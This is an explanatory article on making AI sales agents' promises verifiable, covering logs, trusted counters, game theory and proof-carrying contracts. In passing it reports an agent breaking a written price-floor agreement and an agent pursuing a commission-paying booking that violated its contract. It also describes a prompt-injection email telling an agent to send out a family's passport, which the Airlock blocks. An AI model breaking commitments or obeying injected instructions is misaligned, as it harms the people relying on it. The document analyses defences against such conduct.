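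*Revisiting the Power of Non-Equivocation in Distributed Protocols* (Ben-David, Chan and Shi, 2022) shows that the result is narrower than the figure of 2f + 1 suggests. Rerunning a program is a useful check only if the same inputs always give the same output. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and B would also need the seller's model and confidential instructions to rerun the seller's agent. B could therefore verify that the agent signed only one number 13, but not that a properly working agent would have signed it.

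*Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) also points out that 2f + 1 members are enough only for a weak form of agreement, in which the group may settle on a value that a faulty member proposed. The buyers could therefore all agree on an overstated capacity. If only honest members' values count as valid, the group still needs more than 3f members, unless messages arrive within a known time.

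### Newer hardware and its limits

Work in 2025 and 2026 has made this hardware faster. In *TNIC*, Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) built the counters and authentication into a network card and formally verified the card's security properties. Systems using the card handled up to six times as much traffic as versions using a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor.

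Restarts are a more serious problem than speed. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025) explain in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that a protected area shields its data only while it is running. When the power goes off, the data sits encrypted on a disk. After restarting, the device can verify that it wrote the data but not that the data is the latest version. If the device stores its counter this way, the seller could copy the disk when the counter is at 11, sign a statement numbered 12 for A, cut the power, restore the copy and sign a different statement numbered 12 for B. The paper proves that, for shared storage, such rollbacks can raise the number of machines needed from 2f + 1 to 3f + 1, which cancels the benefit of the hardware.

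A counter that survives power loss is the usual defence, but *Chimera* (2026) describes a dilemma. If the device advances the counter and crashes before saving its data, the two no longer match, and an honest device looks tampered with. If it saves first, an attacker can save several versions under one number and choose between them later.

Partial adoption helps less than one might expect. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Fault Lines*, consider n computers of which m have trusted hardware, and prove that the number of faulty ones must satisfy

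f < max(n/3, m/2).

Nine computers without trusted hardware can tolerate two faulty ones. The limit stays at two if six of them have the hardware and rises to three when a seventh gets it. Below two-thirds coverage, the hardware can speed up agreement but cannot make the group more fault-tolerant. The model excludes rollback attacks, so these figures are optimistic for a seller that controls the power to its own hardware. An open market where many firms lack the hardware would probably gain little fault tolerance from the firms that have it.

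### Choosing slots for promises

All these tools ensure that each slot, or position, holds at most one valid statement. The seller's promises to A and B occupy different slots, entries 12 and 13. Reliable broadcast would deliver both promises to everyone and a trusted counter would certify both, but the seller would still be 30 hours short of what it promised.

*Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* (2022) distinguishes equivocation from evasion, in which a participant sends a message that the rules forbid given what it has already received. Equivocation is easier to detect when delays have no known limit. The promise to B is more like evasion, because it looks fine in isolation but the seller should not have made it after promising 70 hours to A.

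Blockchains have a version of this problem. In Tendermint, a protocol that many blockchains use, validators vote on each block in numbered rounds. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi (2026), in *SoK*, explain that overlapping quorums prevent two blocks from winning in the same round, but not in different rounds. Tendermint therefore adds a locking rule: a validator that has cast its final vote for one block may not support another in a later round unless it sees proof that more than two-thirds of the voting power backed the other block in a recent enough round. The rule is simple because any two different blocks proposed for the same place in the chain conflict. Whether two promises conflict depends on their content, since promising 70 hours for A is compatible with promising 30 for B but not 60.

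A market can turn some conflicts into equivocation by defining slots differently. Suppose the seller's 100 hours come from ten machines with ten free hours each, and the rules define a slot as one machine on one date. A's 70 hours need seven machines and B's 60 need six, which makes thirteen bookings for ten machines, so the seller must book at least three machines twice. Each double booking consists of two signed statements for one slot, so anyone can prove the fault without adding up hours or trusting a capacity figure. Someone must keep a list of the real machines, or the seller could claim to have machines that don't exist.

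With a trusted counter, B could detect the conflict before it buys. If each machine has its own counter for Friday, the first booking moves it from 0 to 1. B's booking would then move it from 1 to 2, and B would see from the old value of 1 that somebody else had already booked the machine.

The best size for a slot depends on what the seller is selling.

| Slot | How selling 130 of 100 hours would show up | Drawback |
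|---|---|---|
| Entry number | As two valid entries | Does not reveal the conflict |
| One machine on one date | At least 3 machines booked twice | Two buyers cannot share a machine |
| One machine for one hour | At least 30 slots booked twice | Each buyer depends on particular machines |
| One numbered hour from a pool of 100 | At least 30 numbers reused or above 100 | The seller supplies the limit of 100 |

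With smaller slots, A can have a machine in the morning and B can have it in the afternoon. But if machine 5 breaks down on Thursday, the seller can't simply move A's job to machine 8, because it has promised machine 5. Numbered hours avoid this by leaving the choice of machine until Friday, but they again rely on the seller's capacity figure. For pooled goods like these, adding up the promised hours achieves the same thing with less paperwork.

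Vague promises are harder to fit into slots. "Priority access on Friday" could become a slot if the rules defined it as first place in Friday's queue. Promising that place to two buyers would then be equivocation. "We will do our best to fit you in" has no obvious slot. Slots can expose only some violations of an exclusivity promise, like the claims to suppliers in Vending-Bench. If the rules create a slot for a customer's exclusive drinks supplier in July, an agent that signs two different names for it has equivocated. But if the agent names one supplier and then places an ordinary order with a competitor, the order goes into a different slot, and a monitor can detect the broken promise only by working out what the two statements mean together.

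## How a visible record makes a promise credible

Suppose the seller's agent promises A 70 machine-hours, files the promise under a new number, and has enough hours left to cover it. A still has to decide whether to turn away another supplier. That decision depends on whether the seller will still want to keep the promise on Friday, when somebody else may be offering twice the price.

The theory of such decisions goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later quoted the book's central claim, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy that watches the bridge burn knows this. Schelling called this commitment, meaning something stronger than a promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond,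 Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can go wrong, gives a similar definition. An actor commits itself when going back on its word would be impossible or would leave it much worse off, and the commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. A signature under "70 hours for A" does not meet this definition by itself.

### Four conditions

According to Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Schelling held that a commitment is useful only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably learns of it. When an agent sells real goods to many customers, its promise must also be compatible with its other promises, and the agent must be able to keep it.

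| Condition | What a log contributes |
|---|---|
| The parties whose decisions depend on the promise can observe it | Nearly everything, once a witnessed checkpoint covers the entry |
| The promise is compatible with the seller's other promises | A way to check, if those promises are in the log and the capacity figure is true |
| Breaking the promise would cost the seller more than it would gain | Evidence for a court, an arbitrator or the next customer |
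| The seller is able to keep the promise | At most a signed claim about capacity, which may be false |

A log entry proves what the agent promised, but the agent may still not deliver the 70 hours if the machines break down or a better offer comes along. Any penalty for breaking the promise has to come from people who read the log and act on it. In the vending-machine contest, Sol undercut a price floor it had agreed to in writing, and management did nothing.

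### What a first mover gains from being observed

Suppose the seller and a rival each decide how many machines to install. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) reproduces the payoffs below from an example by the economist Kyle Bagwell. The machines are an added illustration. Each cell lists the seller's profit first.

| | Rival installs few | Rival installs a normal number |
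|---|---|---|
| Seller installs many | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Seller installs a normal number | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at the same time, the seller does better with a normal number whatever the rival does, since 6 beats 5 and 4 beats 3. The rival can work this out, so it also installs a normal number, and each earns 4. If the seller instead moves first, in full view of the rival, and installs many, the rival's best reply is to install few, because 2 beats 1, and the seller earns 5. Moving first therefore raises the seller's earnings by 1 and lowers the rival's by 2. Games like this, with a leader and a follower, are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

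Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that this advantage can disappear if the rival's information is even slightly unreliable. Suppose the rival receives a report of the seller's choice that is right 99% of the time. If the rival is certain that the seller installs many, it will dismiss a report of a normal number as an error and install few anyway. But then the seller can install a normal number and earn 6, so the rival was wrong to be certain. The same argument applies to any error rate above zero. If neither side chooses at random (game theorists call this playing pure strategies), the only stable outcome is that both install a normal number, as if the seller had not moved first.

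Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the advantage returns once players may randomise. With the payoffs above and 99% accuracy, there is an equilibrium in which the seller installs many 99% of the time. A report of a normal number is then as likely to be wrong as right. The rival responds to such a report by installing few about 49% of the time, which is just enough that the seller gains nothing by switching. The seller earns 4.99 on average, so the noise barely reduces its earnings. Turocy found that such an equilibrium exists as long as reports are at least 75% accurate. But the game also has two other equilibria in which the seller rarely or never installs many, and the mathematics alone does not determine which one people will play.

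Huck and Müller tested this with students in Berlin, who played a similar game for money. Each first mover wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope, and a draw from 100 numbered chips determined whether the outside of the envelope showed the right signal. With 1% errors, 13 of 20 first movers chose the committing action in the first round and 19 did so by the fifth. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a separate ten-round session with 10% errors, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9. Second movers mostly trusted the signal. They ignored a signal of commitment in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas in Bagwell's pure equilibrium they always ignore it.

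*Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) models a second mover who can spend resources to observe the first mover's action more precisely. The model has an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. Looking up a log entry is one way to observe more precisely, and it takes few resources, so an occasional late checkpoint or misread entry probably does not seriously threaten the credibility of logged promises.

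The gap between words and actions is a bigger problem. Bagwell's rival gets a report about the machines, but a log entry that reads "we will install many machines" is only a statement of intent. If the rival believes it, the seller can earn 6 instead of 5 by installing a normal number. However accurately the rival reads the entry, it should ignore the promise unless breaking it would cost the seller more than 1. A bond, which the seller forfeits if it breaks the promise, could create that cost. The seller could also log a signed purchase order from the manufacturer, which is harder to back out of than an announcement.

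### The harm from hidden promises to others

In September 2008 it became known that the insurer A.I.G. did not have enough cash to back the protection it had sold against mortgage defaults. Each investor's contract was valid but worth less because of the others A.I.G. had sold. In *Counterparty risk externality*, Acharya and Bisin (2014) argue that A.I.G. could build up such a position partly because no buyer could see what else it had sold.

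In the worked example, a crisis has a 10% chance of happening, and the seller has 10 units of wealth if it does. Each contract promises the buyer 1 unit in a crisis, so the seller can honour ten contracts. If it has sold more, the buyers share the 10 units in proportion, and the seller bears a cost for every contract it sold, such as lost future business. When that cost is 0.5 per contract, the seller sells about 11 contracts and defaults on 9% of what it promised. When the cost is 0.01, it sells about 548 and defaults on 98%. If the cost is above roughly 0.55, the seller does not default at all.

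The buyers in this model foresee the default and pay less than 0.01 for a contract that would fetch about 0.33 if the seller were sure to honour it, so the overselling leaves them no worse off. The seller bears the loss. By the paper's formulas, it collects about 3.25 in premiums whether it sells 10 contracts or 548, because the buyers are paying for the same 10 units of wealth. When it oversells, the costs of default cut its net gain to 1.35.

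The seller oversells because nobody can see how many contracts it has sold. The price of a contract doesn't depend on that total, so each extra sale brings in another premium. When buyers can see the total, they offer less per contract as it rises above ten. Extra sales then bring in no more money and add to the cost of default, so the seller stops at ten. An honest seller of machine-hours might also want a public record, because it could charge full price for hours that buyers trust it to deliver.

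Publication achieves this only if somebody acts on the information. In slides on the same model, Acharya and Bisin (2011) conclude that a registry closed to market participants is enough only if regulators limit what each firm may sell. The model also assumes that everybody sees each trade as it happens. With a log, B can adjust its price after seeing A's 70 hours, but A has already agreed its own price by the time B's 60 appear. Acharya and Bisin acknowledge that buyers may need to know a seller's planned trades, at least if its behaviour is hard to predict, and that traders may find such disclosure intrusive.

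If the seller rents its machines from a data centre that has oversold them, A may not get what it was promised, even if the seller's own promises add up. Acharya and Bisin show that prices based on the seller's position alone guarantee an efficient result only if nobody both buys and sells the same asset. With resale, the buyer also needs to see the positions of the seller's suppliers, and of their suppliers in turn.

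### When the earlier promise is already public

Bizer and DeMarzo (1992), in *Sequential Banking*, modeled people who borrow from several banks in turn. Earlier loans have priority and later lenders can see them, but a second loan still makes the first less likely to be repaid. The borrower will keep less of any future income and so has less reason to work for it, and the banks cannot observe effort. Banks charge higher interest to cover the risk, and borrowers still end up deeper in debt than they would if they could commit to borrowing from only one bank. A log of past loans would not solve this, and a sum check might find nothing wrong with the second loan.

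The first bank needs a way to respond if the client borrows more later. In *Multiple-Bank Lending, Creditor Rights, and Information Sharing*, Bennardo, Pagano and Piccolo find in their model that sharing information on past debts lowers interest and default rates, and that the market may become fully efficient if banks can also monitor a client's later borrowing. A's agent could similarly monitor the seller's entries until Friday, and its contract could let it cancel or pay less if the seller's promises total more than 90 hours.

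Such a clause needs care because a later promise can also help the earlier promisee. *The Extension of Credit with Nonexclusive Contracts and Sequential Banking Externalities* (De Giorgi, Drenik and Seira, 2023) uses credit card applications to a large bank to measure how an additional credit line affects a person's existing loans. The new credit raised default on the earlier loans by 19 percentage points among borrowers with low credit scores, but lowered it by 5.9 points among those with high scores because they used it to smooth their payments. A seller's new contract may likewise pay for the repairs that keep A's machines running.

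Full disclosure can even make things worse. Leitner, in *Inducing Agents to Report Hidden Trades*, considers traders who can secretly promise the same asset to several others and then default on all of them. He proposes a central office where traders may report their counterparties. The office publishes only the names of those who have reached a set limit. Traders have a reason to report, because an unreported contract lets the counterparty exceed the limit and profit from defaulting. If the office published every contract, anyone who saw that a trader already had one would suspect a planned default and refuse to trade. The effective limit would then be one contract, and traders who no longer feared default might stop reporting to avoid the small cost.

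This worry applies only partly here, because an honest trader in Leitner's model needs just one contract, while a seller with 100 machine-hours has good reasons to serve several customers. But it suggests that a log that shows only whether a seller is over its limit could sometimes work better than one that shows everything.

### Learning agents whose promises bind

In what economists call a commitment game, players can restrict their own choices before they act. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why a one-sided restriction may not help. Two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. If one player binds itself to cooperate, the other still prefers to defect. Both can gain if each binds itself to cooperate on condition that the other does too.

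Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, gave this option to software agents that learn by trial and error. In each round, every agent proposes its own next action, then sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the joint plan. If everyone accepts, the environment carries out the proposed actions; otherwise, all agents choose freely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and to accept it almost every time. They learned to defect when no joint plan was in force. Agents trained without a commitment stage ended up defecting, and so did agents that could offer each other payments under a contract. In another game, one player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, so no single-round plan benefited both players. Agents that could bind themselves for several rounds learned to take turns, for an average gain of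 0.5 each per round. In a game about contributing to a common pool, with up to ten players, the agents accepted more than 99% of joint plans, helped by a training rule that favoured mutually beneficial proposals.

These are small mathematical games, and the agents are not language models. The larger difference is that the environment, unlike a log, forces agents to follow the plans they accept. If two agents only logged promises to cooperate, both could still defect, and their behavior when no plan was in force suggests that they would.

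### Smart contracts

The nearest thing to such an environment outside the laboratory is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically, for example by releasing a payment when a condition holds. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing AI agents with these devices, but also describes weaknesses that blockchain markets have exposed. Whoever orders the transactions can see what others are about to do and insert their own trade just before or after. A log operator that reads a large promise before anyone else could profit in a similar way.

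A program also depends on its inputs. Suppose a smart contract compensates A if Friday's hours do not arrive. The program cannot inspect the machines, so it has to rely on a report from someone who may have a reason to lie.

Sun and colleagues contrast two ways to assure users that an agent will keep a commitment. The designer can require a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the program it promised to run, or can punish violations afterwards. In 2023 such proofs were feasible for models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and made those models run 10 to 20 times slower. Most working systems therefore relied on punishment, which fails when a single violation is profitable enough. Sun and colleagues cite losses of $20 million from one such weakness. An append-only log also depends on punishment, so it offers little protection against an agent that takes deposits and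 disappears.

### Credible threats and rigid promises

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments dual-use, because it strengthens threats as well as offers. Ransomware is more profitable if victims believe the attacker will restore their files once they pay. A shared log could help an extortionist build a record of kept promises, and an operator that checks signatures but not content might never notice. The rival in Bagwell's game also loses from a commitment it observes perfectly, although nobody has threatened it.

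Rigid commitments are dangerous even when their purpose is defensible. The Soviet Union built an automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The system made retaliation credible because there would be little chance to stop it, but for the same reason a false alarm could have been catastrophic. Commercial agents raise a milder version of this problem, because others may believe an agent's promise only to the extent that no human can overrule it. That gives companies a reason to take humans out of the decision, and possibly to race to commit first.

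Hammond and colleagues propose limits on the kinds of commitments agents may make, methods for renegotiating them fairly, and identifiers that let agents build reputations. Reputation can also support threats, but an agent that wants to be known for carrying out threats that bring it losses has to accept those losses and escape punishment. A log fits this approach better than a smart contract does. If the seller's agent promises A 700 hours instead of 70, with a log the seller's manager can still step in, admit the mistake and offer compensation, whereas a smart contract might already have paid out the penalty automatically.

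## Checking conditional promises against each other

The seller's promises to A and B had no conditions, so adding them up was enough to find the conflict. Commercial promises often have conditions. For example, a seller may offer 60 hours if the buyer pays by Wednesday, or if electricity stays cheap. Adding up conditional promises can therefore raise a false alarm, because some of them may never fall due together.

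### The parts and states of a promise

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, meaning groups of programs that deal with one another, have a standard notation for promises. Günay and Yolum, in *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, write

C(x, y, q, p)

for a promise by x to y to bring about p if q holds. Here x is the promisor, y the promisee, q the condition and p the consequence. If the seller offers B 60 hours on Friday provided that B pays by Wednesday, q is the payment and p is the 60 hours. An unconditional promise has a condition that is always true.

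A promise changes state as events happen, and its state determines whether it still takes up capacity.

| State | What has happened | Hours to count for Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | B has not paid but still can | 60 if B pays |
| Active | B has paid | 60 |
| Fulfilled | B has had its hours | 60, already used |
| Violated | Friday has ended without delivery | None, though the seller may owe compensation |
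| Released | B has freed the seller | 0 |
| Expired | Wednesday has passed without payment | 0 |

Software can work out these states from recorded events. *Tosca* (2017) gives an example in which a merchant's quote creates a promise, the customer has ten units of time to pay, and the merchant then has five to ship. The promise expires if the customer pays late, and the merchant violates it by shipping late. *Hercule* (2021), a language for contracts on a blockchain, also derives violations without anyone having to declare a breach. Someone still has to record events such as payment and shipment.

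Who records a commitment's state matters more between companies than within a team. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) give language-model agents a similar set of nine states. The agent that delegated a task verifies the result and updates the state. This suits agents with a shared mission, but in a sale it would let the buyer, B, decide alone whether the seller had delivered. A log could instead hold signed events from both sides, and readers could compute the state from those.

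An entry also has to make clear when an offer becomes binding. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) borrows three rules from contract law. A promise of a gift binds once the promisee relies on it, an offer in return for an act binds once the promisee performs the act, and an offer in return for a promise binds once the promisee makes that promise.

### Consistency in every situation

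A set of promises is consistent if it contains no conflict. Formally, for every situation s that the conditions allow, there must be a feasible course of action a such that, for each promise i,

if qᵢ holds in s, then a brings about pᵢ.

Checking conditional promises against each other takes more than testing whether each one is feasible. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests single promises, for example whether an assistant that offers to send a reminder has any tool for acting later. Each of the seller's promises would pass such a test.

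Günay and Yolum compare promises in pairs. Two promises conflict if their consequences contradict each other and their conditions can be true at the same time. In their example, a conference reviewer promises to review every paper the chair assigns, and also promises not to review papers by colleagues. These promises conflict because the chair may assign a colleague's paper. If the reviewer instead promises to review only assigned papers by non-colleagues, the two conditions can't both be true, so the promises no longer conflict.

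Comparing promises two at a time misses shortages of shared capacity. If an agent has 100 hours available and makes three promises of 40 hours each, any two would fit but all three would not. Günay and Yolum treat such shortages separately, as a problem that appears while the agents are running. In their example, a reviewer might receive five papers but have time to review only three.

A check can also make the opposite error and report a conflict where none exists. Suppose the seller promises 50 hours to A, 50 to B if Thursday's electricity price is above 20 cents, and 50 to C if it is 20 cents or less. The promises total 150 hours, but the seller never owes more than 100, because B's and C's conditions cannot both be met. If C's condition were "below 25 cents", however, a price of 22 cents would trigger all three promises. The same could happen if B's condition referred to the price at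 noon and C's to the average for the day.

### How a solver searches for a bad situation

A solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints. A monitor can use one to look for a situation in which the seller owes too much. Let h be 1 if B's condition holds and 0 if it does not, and let l do the same for C's. The monitor asks for values such that

50 + 50h + 50l > 100 and h + l = 1.

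The solver first tries h = 1. The second constraint then forces l = 0, and the total is 100 hours, which is not too much. It then tries h = 0, which forces l = 1 and gives 100 hours again. No other values remain, so the promises are consistent. If C's limit is 25 cents, both conditions can hold, so the second constraint becomes h + l ≥ 1 and the solver returns h = 1 and l = 1. The monitor can publish that situation, and anyone can confirm by addition that the seller would owe 150 hours.

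Trying every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 situations, and thirty allow more than a billion. Solvers rule out large groups of situations at once and can often handle much bigger problems, but no known method is fast in every case.

To see why, suppose the seller promises all 100 hours to A, and one hour to B if F is true, where F can be any logical formula. These promises conflict exactly when some combination of facts makes F true. A fast general method for finding conflicts would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a formula can be true. That problem is NP-complete, which means that its solutions are easy to check, and that a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Finding a conflict of this kind is also NP-complete,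 because anyone can quickly check a proposed bad situation. Showing that no bad situation exists may be harder still, because there may be no short proof.

Unconditional promises can be just as hard to check if they leave the seller choices, such as "machine 1 or machine 2". Deciding whether one plan can keep all of them is the satisfiability problem. If the promises have both conditions and choices, the monitor may need to search for a new plan in each situation.

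Jobs that cannot be split cause a similar problem. Suppose ten machines have ten free hours each and the seller promises sixteen six-hour jobs, each on a single machine. The jobs total 96 of the 100 free hours, so the sum check passes, but each machine has time for only one job and six buyers get nothing. In *Commitment Management Through Constraint Reification*, Chalmers, Preece and colleagues use scheduling methods to decide how an agent with existing bookings of differing value should respond to a new request. Reification gives each constraint a yes-or-no variable that records whether it is satisfied, so a solver can compare plans that drop different bookings.

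A market can avoid most of this difficulty by restricting what agents may write in the log.

| Permitted promises | How to check them |
|---|---|
| Interchangeable hours with no conditions | Add them up |
| Conditions that compare one published price with fixed limits | Sort the limits and check the total in each price range |
| Groups in which at most one promise can fall due | Add the largest promise from each group |
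| Yes-or-no choices with rules that each link at most two of them | Use a known method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of rules |
| Any promises of interchangeable hours with at most 20 yes-or-no conditions between them | Try all combinations, about a million |

The third row settles the electricity example immediately, since B and C form one group and 50 + 50 = 100. If all the promised hours add up to no more than capacity, the monitor can ignore the conditions. For conditions outside these forms, the log could attach a warning or require the seller to supply a proof of consistency. Otherwise a dishonest seller could write conditions so complicated that no monitor finds the conflict before Friday.

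### Timing, control and hidden facts

A promise about time can mean "at some point" or "throughout". If the seller promises A one hour on machine 5 at some point on Friday and promises B the machine from nine to noon, it can keep both promises by giving A an hour in the afternoon. If it promises B the machine for the whole day, the promises conflict.

Deadlines can also resolve a conflict. Suppose the seller offers A 70 hours if A pays by Wednesday, and B 60 hours if B pays by Thursday. On Tuesday the promises are already inconsistent, because both buyers may pay. If A doesn't pay by Wednesday, the promise to A expires and the conflict ends. If both pay, the seller can't keep both promises. A monitor should therefore report a possible conflict as a warning, and reserve "overcommitted" for active promises that exceed capacity.

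The check also depends on who controls each condition. The seller has to assume that A and B will both pay, since it cannot stop them. But if it promised B 60 hours "if we open a night shift", it can avoid owing those hours by not opening one. A solver should look for a combination of events outside the seller's control that would leave it unable to keep all its promises, whatever it chose to do.

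Whether promises are consistent can depend on the order of events. Suppose the seller has 100 hours on Friday and 100 on Saturday. It has promised A 70 hours on whichever of those days it chooses. It has also promised B 60 hours, on Friday if Thursday's electricity price is high and on Saturday if it is low. If the seller can wait for the price before choosing, it can give A the other day and keep both promises. If it must tell A the day on Wednesday, either choice may leave it owing 130 hours on one day, so the promises are inconsistent. A log entry therefore needs to record when the seller must choose.

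Some conditions depend on facts that only the seller can see. For example, a seller might promise 100 hours to A if its forecast of demand is high, and 100 to B if the forecast is low. The two promises are logically consistent, but the seller could tell A that the forecast was low, tell B that it was high, and sell the hours to C at a better price. The log's rules could make the forecast a slot with one signed value per day, so that telling the buyers different things would be equivocation. The seller could still publish one false value, so a cautious buyer would want a condition that somebody else can verify.

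### Conflicts between rules and contract clauses

Contracts also contain norms, which are rules that require, permit or forbid an act. *Probabilistic Agent Programs* shows that it is not enough to look for an act that one clause requires and another forbids. Suppose an agent has one unit of a resource and may send a unit to A and a unit to B. The permissions are consistent, because no rule forbids either act and the agent can do each one alone, but they fail a second check of whether the agent can do both together. Overselling machine-hours is the same kind of fault, and a tool that only compared "must" with "must not" would miss it.

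Contradictory clauses need not be a problem if one has priority. Günay and Yolum consider an agent that is both an author and a reviewer at the same conference. Authors may not read other people's submissions, but reviewers have to read the ones they receive. The roles are compatible if the reviewer's duty explicitly overrides the author's prohibition. Without such a rule, one agent should not hold both roles. A seller could likewise state that A's booking takes priority over B's. The promise of 60 hours to B would then be conditional on A leaving enough hours unused, and B should see that clause before it pays. Somebody also has to translate the clauses into logic before these methods can be used, and ordinary wording is often too vague for that.

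### Promises that depend on other promises

A promise's condition can refer to another promise. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) allows promises inside both the condition and the consequence of another promise. This is useful when nobody wants to commit first, but it can create a loop in which promises depend on each other.

Suppose A and B plan a joint job on Friday. A promises to contribute 50 hours if B's promise is in force, and B promises the same if A's is in force. Let a and b be 1 if the respective promise is in force and 0 if it is not. The two texts say that

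a = b and b = a.

The promises could both be in force (a = b = 1) or both be inactive (a = b = 0), so the log does not determine whether anyone owes anything. A monitor that starts with no promises in force, and activates one only when its condition already holds, will never activate either. If it starts with both in force and removes those whose conditions fail, it will keep both. The log's rules have to specify which procedure to use.

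Now suppose B promises to contribute only if A's promise is not in force. Then a = b and b = 1 − a. These equations have no solution when a and b must each be 0 or 1. If A's promise is in force, B's must be too, but then A's cannot be. A log should reject such a pair or treat both promises as void.

Kalai and co-authors studied conditional promises in 2010. In their model, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, each player commits to an action that depends on the other players' commitments. Such promises can make cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but conditions can refer to other conditions endlessly, and players must reveal their strategies for committing.

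Program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, replaces promises with programs that read each other's source code before choosing. One simple program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, so a single extra space is enough to prevent cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

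Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains why. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The programs can therefore prove that "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this sentence can also prove P. Both programs find that proof, so both cooperate.

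In the argument, the programs can run for as long as they need, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Lin and colleagues instead have language models read the other side's code and judge how it is likely to behave. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a cooperative game on a grid, but a judgement is weaker than a proof. The approach also needs readable code, and a language model's behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers that another agent cannot usefully read. A and B would therefore have to publish short programs and show that their agents follow them.

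Most business deals can use a simpler method, the all-or-nothing joint plan. In the plans that Zhu and colleagues tested, no promise refers to another, so a plan's length grows only in proportion to the number of steps it covers. A and B could write one log entry that lists each agent's contribution of 50 hours and takes effect only when both have signed it.

### Blocking the act with a proof

All these checks find conflicts between promises that agents have already made. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a five-step method for blocking acts that would break a contract.

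1. The parties sign a contract in a formal language. It contains clauses that must hold at all times, and usually a goal that triggers payment and a deadline with a refund.
2. The agent runs inside the Airlock, a closed environment whose software both parties can verify. The Airlock holds the money and credentials, and the agent can act only through the tools named in the contract.
3. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it submits a request together with a mathematical proof that the action respects the clauses.
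4. The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one.
5. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives the reason and can try again.

The statement in step 4 covers everything the agent cannot see or predict. In every state that complies with the contract and matches what the agent sees, the tool must have at least one possible outcome, and every possible outcome must satisfy the clauses. Without the requirement for at least one outcome, a tool whose description listed none would pass automatically. Because the world may change while the agent works on its proof, the proof must also allow for a set number of automatic control steps during that time.

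In the paper's running example, a family with a budget of €2,000 hires a travel agency's agent. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the contract requires a recorded rating of at least 7 and the hotel has none, so there is no proof that the booking meets the contract. Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the family's passport to an unapproved address. The Airlock rejects both requests without having to detect the conflict of interest or the trick.

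A fixed rule can be stricter than the contract requires. A cap of €600 a night for three nights would protect the budget, but it would forbid one night at €900 and two at €500, even though the total is only €1,900. With proofs, the agent may choose any combination it can show is within budget.

Ciliberto and colleagues also describe a payment ledger that reserves money before the agent spends it, and the same idea would work for machine-hours. If the seller has already reserved R hours, its agent may promise another q only if

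R + q ≤ 100.

The promise of 70 hours to A passes, but the promise of 60 to B fails. A promise of 30 to B would pass. Since the Airlock records the reservation before sending the promise, a crash between the two steps cannot leave a promise uncounted. The contract could also limit the total separately at each electricity price, and the agent could then prove that 50 hours each for A, B and C are safe. The agent does the difficult search and the Airlock only checks the result, so complicated conditions would delay the seller's own sales instead of defeating the monitor.

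The paper proves that a contract's clauses hold at every moment from when it starts until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. A standard contract pays out only if the agent has reached the goal. If the contract has a deadline, either payment or termination begins by then. These results depend on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to be honest.

| Assumption | What could go wrong for the machine-hours |
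|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the promise of 60 hours through |
| The descriptions of the tools cover everything that can happen | They leave out breakdowns |
| The contract starts in a compliant state, and automatic steps keep it there | The control software reserves hours beyond the limit |
| The Airlock runs as specified | It checks a promise of 30 hours and sends one of 60 |
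| The records describe the world correctly | The 100 hours do not exist |
| The clauses express the protection the parties want | Slow machines count as full machine-hours |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | It sells more hours by private email |

The second assumption can reduce how much an agent can promise. If up to four of the ten machines might break down, the agent can prove only that it can keep promises of up to 60 hours. A seller that wants to offer all 100 needs a weaker clause, such as one that promises refunds after a breakdown. It is also unclear how often agents would find the proofs in time and what resources this would take. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest how to measure this but don't report a trial.

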